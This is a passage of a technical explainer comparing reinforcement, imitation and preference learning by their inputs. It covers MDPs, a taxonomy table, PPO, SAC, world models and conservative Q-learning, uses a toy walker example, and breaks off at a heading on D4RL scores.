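# Reinforcement learning, imitation and preference learning compared by what each requires

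## The decision problem, and the table that sorts its variants

Reinforcement learning, imitation learning and preference learning are ways of training a system that has to make many decisions in a row, such as a robot or a game-playing program. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a numerical reward that scores the result. In imitation learning, it learns to copy recorded examples of someone doing the task well. In preference learning, a person compares two attempts and marks the better one. The three methods share most of their mathematics, and many working systems combine them, but they differ in what someone must supply before training can start. That difference often determines which method to use. For example, a hospital may have ten years of treatment records but should not experiment on patients, so it can't use trial and error, however good the algorithm is.

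### The Markov decision process

All of these methods work on the same mathematical object, the Markov decision process, or MDP. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, build it from six parts:

- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, the situations in which the system can find itself;
- a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$;
- the dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
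- the reward $R(s, a, s')$, a number that scores that step;
- the start distribution $p_0(s)$, from which the first state comes;
- the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If earlier events also matter, the designer has to include them in the state. For example, a full description of a chess position includes whether each side may still castle, which depends on earlier moves.

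A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is what training changes. An episode begins in a state drawn from $p_0$. The policy picks an action, the dynamics produce the next state, a reward arrives, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. The number of decisions in an episode is its horizon, $H$. The return is the sum of the rewards, with the discount applied:

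$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The goal is a policy with the highest expected return. Planning researchers often write the same problem as minimising expected cost, which only changes the sign of the objective.

Hao Sun, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, writes out the probability of a whole episode $\tau$ as a product. In the notation above, the formula that Sun (2023) gives in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* is

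$$p_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Training can change only the $\pi$ factors. But each state depends on the actions before it, so a new policy also changes which states occur. This causes distribution shift, the gap between the states or actions in the training data and those the learned policy produces.

To compare actions, the algorithms need a measure of how good a position is. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards when $\pi$ makes every decision. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed as $a$. Subtract one from the other and the result is the advantage, $\mathrm{Adv}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which is positive when $a$ beats the policy's average choice in that state. (Most papers write the advantage as $A^\pi$.) Action values obey a recursion, the Bellman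 equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\Big[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[ Q^\pi(s',a') \big] \Big]$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The outer average is over possible next states, so computing it exactly requires $P$. An algorithm without $P$ has to estimate the average from samples, and its access to the environment determines how it can collect them.

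### Two routes to a goal

A small MDP illustrates these quantities. A walker starts in state A and wants to reach a goal. The action "safe" leads from A to B, and from B to the goal. The action "short", available only in A, leads directly to the goal with probability 0.6 and into a pit with probability 0.4. Each move gives a reward of −1, with a further +10 for reaching the goal or −10 for falling into the pit. The episode ends at the goal or in the pit.

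| From | Action | Leads to | Probability | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | B | 1 | −1 |
| B | safe | goal | 1 | −1 + 10 = 9 |
| A | short | goal | 0.6 | −1 + 10 = 9 |
| A | short | pit | 0.4 | −1 − 10 = −11 |

With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), B has value 9, so $Q(\text{A}, \text{safe}) = -1 + 9 = 8$ and $Q(\text{A}, \text{short}) = 0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times (-11) = 1$. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability has value 4.5 in A, which gives "safe" an advantage of 3.5 and "short" an advantage of −3.5. The best policy always chooses "safe". Discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$ reduces the value of "safe" only to 7.1, and "short" becomes the better choice only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.22.

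The example is designed so that the worse choice usually earns more. Six short trips in ten end with a return of 9, while the safe route always earns 8, so anyone who watches a single trip will more often than not see "short" do better. They can tell that it is the worse choice only by averaging over many trips or by knowing the probabilities.

### Four things a learner may receive

The first possible input is an environment to act in, and the second is a reward. Many papers treat these as one thing, but *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a 2026 study of reinforcement learning environments, separates them. The environment consists of states, actions and dynamics, and a task adds a reward to it, so one environment can have any number of tasks. The walker's world shows why this separation is useful. If the map stays the same but the penalty for each move rises from 1 to 9, the safe route is worth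 −8 and the short one −7. The best policy switches from the safe route to the short one, although the dynamics have not changed.

Moerland and colleagues remark that a learner's access to the reward usually mirrors its access to the dynamics. This is true of a video game, where the program that computes the next frame also updates the score. In other tasks, the dynamics are available but the reward is not. In Sun's example of a humanoid robot that should walk like a person, a simulator can compute where the limbs go, but nobody has a good formula for how human the gait looks. Driving "safe and well" raises the same difficulty. For sorting methods, an external reward is one that comes with the task and that the learner can query on new behaviour. A reward that appears only in old records does not qualify, because it covers only what somebody already did.

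Records of behaviour are the third input. A behaviour dataset holds states and actions from some earlier policy, good or bad. If the policy came from someone competent at the task, the records count as demonstrations. According to Sun, offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed log, uses state, action, next state and reward, while offline imitation works without the reward. In the walker's world, a guide who always takes the safe route leaves just two distinct state–action pairs, (A, safe) and (B, safe). They show what to do, but not why, or what would have happened if the guide had chosen "short". A log from walkers who chose at random would look much less expert, but if it included rewards, it would hold enough information to compare the two routes.

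The fourth input is preference data, which consists of pairs of behaviours with a label on the better one. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) writes each item as a triple of a query, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. People can often judge which of two attempts is better even when they could not produce a good attempt themselves or score one. But the labels don't record how much better the preferred behaviour was. Suppose a judge compares one safe trip with one short trip and picks whichever earned more. The short trip wins 60 per cent of the time, earning 9 against 8, but the labels don't show that its losses are enormous. Counting wins by route would therefore favour the wrong route, so a learner has to do more with such labels than count them.

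When the reward is missing, one common remedy is to learn a reward model, a function fitted to demonstrations or comparisons. The model then scores new behaviour in place of the external reward. It is therefore more a product of training than an input.

### Grades of access to the dynamics

"Access to the environment" covers several quite different situations, and the literature has more names for them than it needs.

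The weakest grade is a log of past transitions. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 doctoral thesis that classifies these forms of access, describes it as a fixed dataset whose state–action pairs come from a distribution someone else chose. If a log of the walker's world contains three short trips, there is a 22 per cent chance that all three reached the goal. The learner would then estimate "short" at 9 and "safe" at 8, and it could not collect more trips to correct the mistake.

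Rollouts, which come next, are episodes that the learner produces by running its current policy. The learner may try any policy, but each episode begins from the start distribution and its steps must be taken in order. Moerland and colleagues call this irreversible access because an action cannot be undone, and note that acting in the real world provides it by definition. A hundred rollouts of "short" would give an average return near 1, with a standard error of about 1, which is precise enough to distinguish that return from 8.

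A simulator usually allows more, because a programmer can start it from a chosen state. The thesis distinguishes a local simulator, which lets the learner return to any state it has already visited, from a generative model, or global simulator, which lets it pick any state, visited or not, and any action, and receive a next state. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, justifies studying the generative model on the grounds that simulators of complex real environments exist and that the idealised case provides a benchmark for theory even where they do not.

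The local version is the more practical of the two. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, a 2023 paper, points out that it can be implemented by saving a checkpoint of the simulator, and that states the learner has already seen are known to be plausible, whereas an arbitrary combination of joint angles and velocities might never occur. The paper also argues that restarts avoid wasted travel. If B were fifty moves from A, a learner using rollouts would have to make those fifty moves before every look at B, while a learner with restarts could begin at B and spend its effort on the part it is unsure of. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2025, considers two intermediate arrangements, one in which the learner receives a ready-made distribution of informative starting states and one in which it also has a local simulator.

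The top grade is a fully known rule, which gives the learner the probability of every next state, so it can compute the Bellman average exactly, without sampling. For "short", that means multiplying out 0.6 and 0.4 once. Board games with fixed rules belong to this grade. So does text generation, where the next state is the old text plus one more token (a word or piece of a word). Moerland and colleagues match algorithms to grades. Value iteration, a classical planning method, uses the full probabilities. Monte Carlo tree search, familiar from Go programs, uses samples from states of its choosing. Q-learning needs only to move forward and observe what happens.

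A learner with a higher grade of access can always simulate a lower one. If it knows the probabilities, it can sample from them, and if it has a generative model, it can step through an ordinary episode with $H$ queries. Moerland and colleagues observe that higher grades are harder to obtain, with full probabilities typically the hardest.

In theory, the grade of access matters a good deal. The *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* thesis studies learners that must find a near-best member of a given set of policies. It uses the set's "spanning capacity" as a worst-case measure of how hard exploration can be. With a generative model, spanning capacity determines how many samples the hardest problems require. With rollouts alone, the thesis constructs a set of policies for which the number of samples grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity. It also gives an algorithm that combines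 a local simulator with informative starting states, and proves guarantees for it that are impossible with weaker access. These results show that a better simulator can help more than a better algorithm, but they are worst-case theorems and do not predict how far apart two algorithms will score on an ordinary benchmark.

### The published table

In 2025 van der Schaar and Sun presented a tutorial, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Alignment*, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The accompanying paper contains a table, given below, that sorts seven problem settings by what is available and lists typical algorithms, or solvers, for each.

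| Setting | External dynamics | External reward | Learned reward | Behaviour dataset | Example solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | yes | yes | no | no | PPO, TD3, SAC |
| Offline RL | no | no | yes or no | yes | BC, CQL, WGCSL |
| Imitation learning | yes | no | no | yes | BC, AOC, GAIL |
| Inverse RL | yes | no | yes | yes | BC, AIRL |
| Offline inverse RL | no | no | yes | yes | BC, AOC, SBIL |
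| Learning from demonstrations | yes | yes | no | yes | DQNfD, DDPGfD, AlphaStar |
| Preference-based RL | yes | no | yes | preference data | CPL, T-REX, RLHF, DPO |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient, a relative of SAC) all learn by trial and error. BC, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. CQL is conservative Q-learning, and WGCSL is weighted goal-conditioned supervised learning. AOC, the accountable offline controller, bases its decisions on a stored corpus of earlier decisions. GAIL is generative adversarial imitation learning, AIRL is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and SBIL is strictly batch imitation learning. DQNfD (more often written DQfD) and DDPGfD add demonstrations to two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaStar is DeepMind's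 player of the video game StarCraft II. The last row contains contrastive preference learning, trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation.

A "yes" under external dynamics means that the learner can run its policy and see what happens. The column has only two values, so it doesn't distinguish between rollouts, restarts and a fully known transition rule. It also marks the boundary between online and offline learning. Sun (2024) states in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this boundary depends on access to the dynamics, not to the reward. A learner that can no longer get human judgments is therefore still online if it can keep generating new behaviour.

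Imitation learning and inverse RL have identical inputs in the table but differ in the learned reward column. Inverse RL fits an explicit reward to the demonstrations and then optimises it, while imitation learning learns the behaviour directly. The two offline settings are harder to tell apart from the ticks alone because they differ in what the dataset contains. In Sun and van der Schaar's descriptions for the 2024 version, the offline RL log includes rewards, whereas offline inverse RL has demonstrations and no access to a reward. Offline RL still does not get a "yes" under external reward, since the learner cannot query the logged rewards on anything new. Learning from demonstrations has the richest inputs, since it starts from recorded behaviour and then continues with ordinary trial and error.

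The table goes back at least to October 2023, when Sun published a version with six rows. It had no row for preferences because Sun classed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a form of inverse RL, treating the human comparisons as demonstrations. Sun also listed T-REX under inverse RL. The dataset column was headed "(Near)-Expert Demonstration", which Sun shortened to "Demonstration" in March 2024. That version kept the six rows and put AIRL beside T-REX, and a learned reward was optional for imitation learning. Sun's May 2024 paper with van der Schaar added a preference row with "Paired" in the dataset cell, moved T-REX into it, and removed the optional reward model from imitation learning. By 2025 "Paired" had become "Preference" and the column had its present name, "Behavior Dataset". The new heading is broader than the original because a behaviour dataset can come from a policy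 that isn't worth imitating.

Each row describes what is available in a setting, but an algorithm may use less. Behaviour cloning appears in four of the seven rows, two with dynamics and two without, and uses only pairs of states and actions in all four. Sun's 2023 paper reads its own table this way when it says that one method works wherever behaviour cloning can be applied. A "yes" under external dynamics therefore does not show that a given algorithm in that row ever performs a rollout. Whether an algorithm is in a fitting row depends on what it uses, which has to be checked in its training procedure.

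## PPO and SAC: simulator and reward both available

The first row of the published table describes a learner that can run its policy in an environment and receive a reward for its actions. The usual test case is a simulated walking robot. In the physics simulator MuJoCo, robots such as Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs) and Ant (four legs) are rewarded mainly for moving forward. The state includes joint angles and velocities, and an action sets the force at each joint. The simulator computes the next state and the reward at every step, for as many episodes as the available compute allows.

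PPO and SAC both use a simulator and a reward, but they treat the resulting data differently. PPO is on-policy, so it learns from rollouts of its current policy and then discards them. SAC is off-policy and keeps learning from transitions that much older policies produced.

### One PPO update

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which was developed at OpenAI. PPO trains a policy network together with a value function $V$ that predicts the return from each state. Each update begins with rollouts, in which the current policy acts for a set number of steps (2,048 in the MuJoCo experiments).

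PPO then estimates the advantage of each recorded action. It first computes how much better each step turned out than $V$ predicted, and then adds up these surprises, giving later ones less weight:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The sum runs to the end of the batch. With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate relies on $V$ after a single step, and with $\lambda = 1$ it relies mostly on the rewards that followed. Schulman and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$.

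The third step changes the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

usually with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Suppose the walker from the earlier example chooses "safe" and "short" with equal probability, so their advantages are 3.5 and −3.5. Raising "safe" from 0.5 to 0.6 brings its ratio to 1.2 and the ratio of "short" to 0.8. Past that point the objective stops improving, so there is no reason to move further until new rollouts arrive. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided. If a bad gradient step had pushed "safe" down to 0.3, its ratio of 0.6 would count in full and the next step would push it back up.

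PPO collects a batch of 2,048 environment steps, makes ten passes over it in minibatches of 64, for a total of 320 gradient steps, and then discards the batch and collects another. A million environment steps therefore allow about 488 rounds of collection and training.

### One SAC update

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues published SAC in *Soft Actor-Critic* in January 2018. After each action, SAC stores the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer that holds the latest million transitions. It then draws 256 of them at random and takes a gradient step.

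SAC also changes the goal. It maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \,\big], \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

This is the maximum-entropy objective, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much reward the learner should give up for more randomness. The best policy under it chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q$ now counts future entropy as well as reward. For the walker, with action values of 8 and 1, the policy chooses "safe" 99.9 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 7. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the objective approaches the ordinary one. The entropy bonus keeps the policy exploring and stops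 it from committing early to one of several actions that look equally good.

The gradient step first corrects the action-value networks. For each stored transition, SAC samples a fresh action $a'$ from the current policy in state $s'$ and computes a soft Q target:

$$y = r + \gamma \Big[ \min_{j=1,2} \bar{Q}_j(s', a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s') \Big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

It then moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$. The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target from changing abruptly. SAC trains two $Q$ networks and uses the lower estimate because some estimates will be too high by chance, and a policy trained to maximize them will favour the actions they overrate.

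Next, SAC adjusts the policy at the stored states to lower $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - \min_j Q_j(s,a)$, which favours actions with high estimated value and penalises putting too much probability on a few actions.

In the first version of SAC, Haarnoja and colleagues set the temperature indirectly, by multiplying the reward by 5 on most tasks and by 10 or 20 on the two humanoids. They had to tune this multiplier by hand. If it was too small, the policy stayed almost uniform, and if it was too large, the policy stopped exploring early. Their December 2018 follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, replaced the hand-tuning with a target entropy. The temperature now rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random.

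### Why old data still works for SAC

A stored transition records that action $a$ in state $s$ earned reward $r$ and led to $s'$. This record remains valid however much the policy changes later. Only $a'$ in the target depends on the policy, and SAC resamples it each time it reuses the transition.

PPO's advantage estimate is computed from many later steps in which the old policy chose the actions. Once the policy has improved, it would act differently in those steps, so the estimate no longer matches the current policy. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the action at one step, but not for later actions or for which states the old policy visited.

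In principle, importance sampling can correct for all of this with more such ratios, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlashSAC* that the ratios vary far too much when actions have many dimensions. The Unitree G1 humanoid in one recent benchmark has 37 controlled joints. If the policy treats the joints independently and a new version makes each recorded joint command 10 per cent more likely, the whole action becomes 34 times more likely. If each command becomes 10 per cent less likely, the action becomes about 49 times less likely. A handful of old samples would then dominate the update.

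SAC's reuse of old data is also limited, because its target needs a good value estimate for the action the policy would choose now, and the buffer may contain nothing similar. SAC can correct an overestimate because it keeps acting. When the policy tries the overrated action, the worse-than-predicted result enters the buffer. A learner with only a fixed log can't make this correction, which is the problem CQL addresses.

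### Returns on the simulated robots

Schulman and colleagues trained PPO for one million steps on each of seven MuJoCo tasks, with three random seeds per task. They rescaled the returns so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The best version that penalised large policy changes instead averaged 0.74. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, because it scored far below the random policy on HalfCheetah. PPO also beat the older algorithms they compared it with on almost all the continuous control tasks.

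The Atari results were less one-sided. PPO had the highest average reward during training in 30 of 49 games, with ten million steps per game. But in the last 100 episodes, ACER, an algorithm that reuses old experience, led in 28 games and PPO in 19.

The first SAC paper tested the algorithm on six tasks, including a 17-dimensional and a 21-dimensional humanoid, with five seeds. SAC roughly matched its competitors on the easier tasks and beat them by a wide margin on the harder ones. It also learned considerably faster than PPO, a difference Haarnoja and colleagues attribute to the large batches PPO needs on complex tasks.

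Both papers plot their MuJoCo returns as curves. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, which introduced TD3, give numbers for the best average return within one million steps:

| Task | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,795 | 2,347 | 9,637 |
| Hopper | 2,165 | 2,997 | 3,564 |
| Walker2d | 3,318 | 1,284 | 4,683 |
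| Ant | 1,083 | 655 | 4,372 |

These figures put PPO ahead of SAC on two of the four tasks, which is hard to reconcile with SAC's own results, and Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge a discrepancy. The December SAC paper compared SAC with TD3's published code and found SAC ahead on the harder tasks. Each team's algorithm came first in its own paper, so the 2018 rankings reflect tuning as much as the algorithms themselves.

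An experiment on a real robot gives more persuasive evidence that SAC needs relatively little data. Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to train Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk without any simulation. Training took 160,000 environment steps, or about two hours, and a person reset the robot when it fell or drifted too far. The robot could then handle a slope, wooden blocks and steps, although it had trained only on flat ground.

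### Where the two stand in 2025 and 2026

PPO is still the standard algorithm for training legged robots in simulation, according to Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*. Modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel on one graphics card, so fresh data is cheap and discarding it costs little. (PPO also has a second career in tuning language models on human feedback.)

Standard SAC did badly in these simulators, and Sabatini and colleagues traced the failures to fairly mundane causes. One was that simulators end episodes after a fixed time, and a careless implementation treats this as if the robot had fallen. SAC then learns to expect no future reward from states where the robot was walking well. With this and other problems fixed, SAC matched PPO's returns on quadrupeds and beat them on humanoids, across seven robots, using reward functions designed for PPO. It still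 took more wall-clock time, making 200 gradient steps per round of data collection to PPO's 20.

Other groups also report that SAC trains faster in wall-clock time. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used SAC to train humanoid walking policies in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, much faster than PPO. Kim and colleagues compared their SAC variant with PPO as part of tests covering more than 60 tasks. The two performed about equally on low-dimensional tasks, such as four-legged walking and gripping, but the variant did much better on humanoids and many-fingered hands.

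Those comparisons come from people who were developing SAC variants, so some caution is reasonable. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) compares the two on a simulated space robot with two arms. SAC reached 80 per cent success with all five seeds, after a median of 1.6 million steps, while PPO failed to reach it in 4 million. PPO had learned to loiter, collecting the intermediate rewards meant to guide it towards the target, and it still did so after 12.5 times more training. This is a single task, but the result agrees with the larger studies that SAC's advantage grows when the task is high-dimensional or data is hard to collect. PPO remains a sensible default otherwise.

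### What a second attempt is worth

An environment and a reward are useful together because they let the learner correct its mistakes. In the walker's world, if the first "short" trip happens to return 9, the learner rates "short" above "safe" and takes it more often, so it collects more data on the action it has overrated. After ten trips with six successes, the average return of "short" has fallen to 1, and the learner prefers "safe". PPO uses the average across its rollouts, while SAC's squared-error fit pulls $Q(\text{A}, \text{short})$ towards the same mean.

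This requires both the environment, to produce further trips, and an external reward, to mark the falls as bad.

Underestimates are harder to correct. If the first "short" trip ends in the pit, a greedy learner may never try "short" again. That would be harmless here, since "short" really is worse, but in other problems it could make the learner miss the best action. SAC's entropy bonus reduces this risk by keeping some probability on actions that currently look poor.

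### Learning the dynamics instead

PPO and SAC do not predict the next state. Other algorithms learn a world model, an approximation of the dynamics, and use it in place of some of the real interaction. DeepMind's MuZero, published in *Nature* in 2020, learned such a model for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games and chose its moves by searching ahead in it. It could search without being given the rules, but it still had to learn from real games.

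The Dreamer line of agents uses the model differently, by training a policy on imagined rollouts. Its fourth version, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe, went furthest in replacing interaction. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, entirely from recorded play. The training had three phases:

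1. The model learned to predict video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. It learned to predict the recorded actions and rewards for each task, which produced an initial policy and a learned reward model.
3. Reinforcement learning improved that policy on imagined rollouts, with a penalty for straying too far from the initial one.

This removed the need for an environment during training, but the recordings still had to show the relevant parts of the game, and at least some of them needed action labels and rewards. Dreamer 4 is therefore an offline RL method when judged by its inputs. The published table has a column for a learned reward but none for learned dynamics.

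One way a model can go wrong is by accumulating errors, since each frame it imagines becomes input for the next. Hafner and colleagues found that one common way of training video models let subtle errors build up over long rollouts. They changed what the network predicts and added a little noise to the past frames it receives so that small flaws would matter less.

The second is missing evidence. A model fitted to the earlier log of three lucky "short" trips may put the chance of success at 100 per cent. Ten thousand imagined trips will then repeat the error, whereas a few real ones would probably expose it. Kim and colleagues note that world models can also require much more computation per training step, both to learn accurate dynamics and to plan with them, which often limits their use where training time matters.

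### What the setting costs

Training takes a lot of experience even with a good simulator. In each training run, Sabatini and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated robots for 24 steps in each of up to 800 rounds, or about 157 million steps. At 0.02 seconds a step, that is 36 days of continuous walking for one robot. Minitaur's two hours show that real-world training is possible, but Minitaur is a simpler machine and someone was there to pick it up.

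A simulator can also be inaccurate. Engineers train a policy, try it on the real robot, discover that some friction or delay was missing, fix the simulator and train again. Seo and colleagues reduce the problem by randomly varying the simulated robot's mass, friction and control delays, and by pushing it every few seconds. The policy then has to work across many slightly different simulations, one of which may resemble the real world. This makes learning harder, and they found that PPO struggled under the strongest pushes.

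Designing the reward takes the most human judgment. Seo and colleagues report that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, and they present their own, with fewer than ten, as an improvement. The reward that Sabatini and colleagues used for the Unitree H1 humanoid has thirteen, with weights ranging from −200 for falling over to about one ten-millionth for jerky joint movement. Real robots may also need extra equipment to measure success. Minitaur's reward relied on motion capture to estimate the robot's speed, and it also penalised specific postures that kept making the robot fall. Even a detailed reward doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. Sabatini and colleagues found that policies with high rewards on the G1 humanoid did not always move naturally.

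## CQL: a fixed log with rewards and no simulator

Offline reinforcement learning starts from a fixed log of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, such as a hospital's treatment records with a reward attached to each outcome. SAC usually works very badly when it trains only on such a log and never acts, even though the log has the same form as its replay buffer. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which adds a penalty to the training of the action values and often makes this approach work.

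### Why Q-learning fails on a fixed log

Ordinary Q-learning moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

SAC draws $a'$ from its policy instead of taking the maximum, but training pushes that policy towards actions with high estimated values, so the effect is similar.

The log supplies $r$ and $s'$ but not $a'$. If nobody took $a'$ in $s'$, the network's value for it is a guess extrapolated from other actions. Some guesses will be too high, and taking the maximum selects those. Suppose a state has ten untested actions, all worth 0, and each guess is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest guess is then too high 99.9 per cent of the time.

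Bootstrapping, which means computing one estimate from another, spreads the error. Suppose state B in the walker's world also had an action "jump" that never appears in the log, and the network estimated its value at 30. The target for "safe" in A would become −1 + 30 = 29, even though the log contains the correct rewards for the whole safe route. With no new rollouts to correct it, the error moves back one step at a time in a longer problem, and it can grow without limit where states form loops.

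Kumar and colleagues found that on one Hopper log, SAC's predictions were about 26 trillion above the policy's true return, even though SAC takes the lower of two value estimates to limit overestimation. Taking the lowest of twenty estimates still left predictions about 885,000 too high.

During training, only the actions can be unfamiliar, because the targets use values only at states in the log. The policy can still reach unfamiliar states after deployment.

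### The CQL penalty

CQL lowers the values of actions that the log does not support. Let $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ be the behaviour policy, estimated as the share of visits to $s$ in which the log shows action $a$, and let $\mu(a \mid s)$ be a distribution over the actions whose values should come down. CQL minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big],$$

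where $\mathcal{D}$ is the log and $y$ is the usual target. The first term pushes down the values of actions that $\mu$ picks, the second pushes up the values of logged actions, and the third fits the target. (This $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with SAC's temperature.)

If the learner stores a separate number for every state–action pair, the solution is simple. Apart from a common factor for how often $s$ occurs, the part of the objective that involves $Q(s,a)$ is

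$$\alpha\big(\mu(a \mid s) - \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\big)\,Q(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

CQL lowers an action's estimated value if $\mu$ picks it more often than it appears in the log, and raises it if $\mu$ picks it less often. The penalty grows without limit as the action becomes rarer in the log. The corrections average to zero over the logged actions, so they change the relative values of actions but not the average estimated value of the logged behaviour.

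Suppose the walker's log contains nine safe episodes and one short one, which happened to reach the goal. Ordinary Q-learning estimates "safe" at 8 and "short" at 9, and picks the wrong route. Now let $\mu$ be uniform and $\alpha = 0.5$:

| Action in A | Share of the log | Naive value | Correction | CQL value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.9 | 8 | −0.5 × (0.5/0.9 − 1) = +0.2 | 8.2 |
| short | 0.1 | 9 | −0.5 × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = −2 | 7 |

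The choice flips to "safe", as it would for any $\alpha$ above about 0.23. CQL lowers its value estimate for "short" because only one episode supports it. It cannot detect that the short trip was lucky.

The same caution can do harm. In a log with ninety short trips, 54 of them successful, and ten safe ones, the naive values of 1 for "short" and 8 for "safe" are now correct. With $\alpha = 0.5$ CQL still chooses "safe", but with $\alpha = 2$ the values become 1.9 and 0, so it chooses "short", the more common action in the log, and risks the pit.

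The most common version of CQL makes $\mu$ proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a))$ rather than uniform, so the penalty is largest for the actions with the highest current Q-values. On the first walker's log, with $\alpha = 0.5$, Q settles at about 8.2 for "safe" and 7.6 for "short". Kumar and colleagues added this version to SAC with about 20 extra lines of code.

### What the lower bound guarantees

The main theorem concerns the value of a policy $\pi$ when $\mu = \pi$. If $\alpha$ is large enough, then with high probability

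$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\hat{Q}(s,a)\big] \le V^\pi(s)$$

for every state in the log, where $\hat{Q}$ is CQL's estimate. So the policy should do at least as well as CQL predicts. The reason is that the average penalty under $\pi$ in each state is

$$\alpha \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)},$$

which is never negative, and is zero only if $\pi$ matches the log.

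If the Bellman averages were known exactly, the bound would hold for any positive $\alpha$. With a finite log, the penalty must also outweigh sampling error, so smaller logs need a larger $\alpha$. For a walker who picks either route with equal probability, the value estimated from the nine-and-one log is 8.5, while the true value is 4.5. The bound holds here only if $\alpha$ is at least 2.25, so the 0.5 that corrected the choice of route is too small.

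The theorem bounds the policy's average value but not the value of each action, so "safe" in the table above ends up slightly above its true value of 8. Dropping the term that raises logged actions would bound every action's value, but it would also make the estimates much more pessimistic. On the Hopper log with the 26-trillion error, the estimate of the policy's value was 157 below the true value with this simpler penalty and 7 below with standard CQL. Kumar and colleagues proved the bound for tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but not for deep networks in general.

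### Scores on D4RL

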